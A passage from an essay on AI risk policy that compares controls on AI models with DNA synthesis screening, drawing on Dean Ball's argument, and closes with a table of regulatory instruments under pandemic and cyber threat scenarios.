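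Their self-interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, and Dean Ball, a critic of rules on AI models, had reached the same conclusion more than two years earlier. In an early-2024 essay for Hyperdimensional, he doubted that chatbots would add much to what an attacker could find on the internet, citing RAND's trial. He also backed mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders, export controls on synthesis equipment, identity checks on customers of automated laboratories and data centres, and diplomacy to persuade other countries to do the same.

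Ball's main argument is that controls on software are hard to enforce. Software spreads like any other knowledge, and he thought a government could keep dangerous models and data from a determined attacker only with something like China's internet controls. Laboratories and synthesis machines are physical and specialised, so a state can regulate them without restricting speech or research. He also doubted that computing thresholds would catch the right models. One model that designs RNA sequences had cost only about $1,000 in rented computing to train. He did not object to standards for AI in particular uses, such as medical devices or government purchasing.

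Later evidence on how much models help beginners is mixed, but his argument about enforcement doesn't depend on it. Attackers have since used downloadable models for hacking, which strengthens his argument.

Screening does nothing against cyberattacks, so the case for it depends entirely on the danger of engineered pandemics. But that case requires fewer premises than the case for any rule on AI developers. Someone who believes that AI adds nothing to the danger can still support screening, because it works the same way whether an attacker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a university. Its weakness is that every supplier has to take part, which explains Ball's interest in diplomacy. The Senate's screening bill has stalled.

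The table shows what would remain of each rule if a legislator accepted only one of the two cases:

| Instrument | If only the pandemic case holds | If only the cyber case holds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Compulsory tests for biology, to gather information and set off agreed precautions | Tests for hacking, with a clear trigger. The voluntary US framework could continue |
| Staged or identity-checked access | Lasting checks on the few people who need dangerous biological abilities | A temporary head start for defenders |
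| Published safety frameworks | Keep the state laws much as they are | Rewrite them to count many small losses and help given to human hackers |
| Incident reporting | Useful mainly if it covers attempts | Strongly justified, with a lower threshold than the state laws set |
| Outside audits | Strongly justified, because failures would otherwise stay hidden | Useful, but attacks already expose many failures |
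| Power to halt a model | Mainly before release, on agreed warning signs | For AI agents attacking on their own, not for ordinary crime |
| Synthesis screening | Strongly justified, even if AI adds nothing to the danger | No use |
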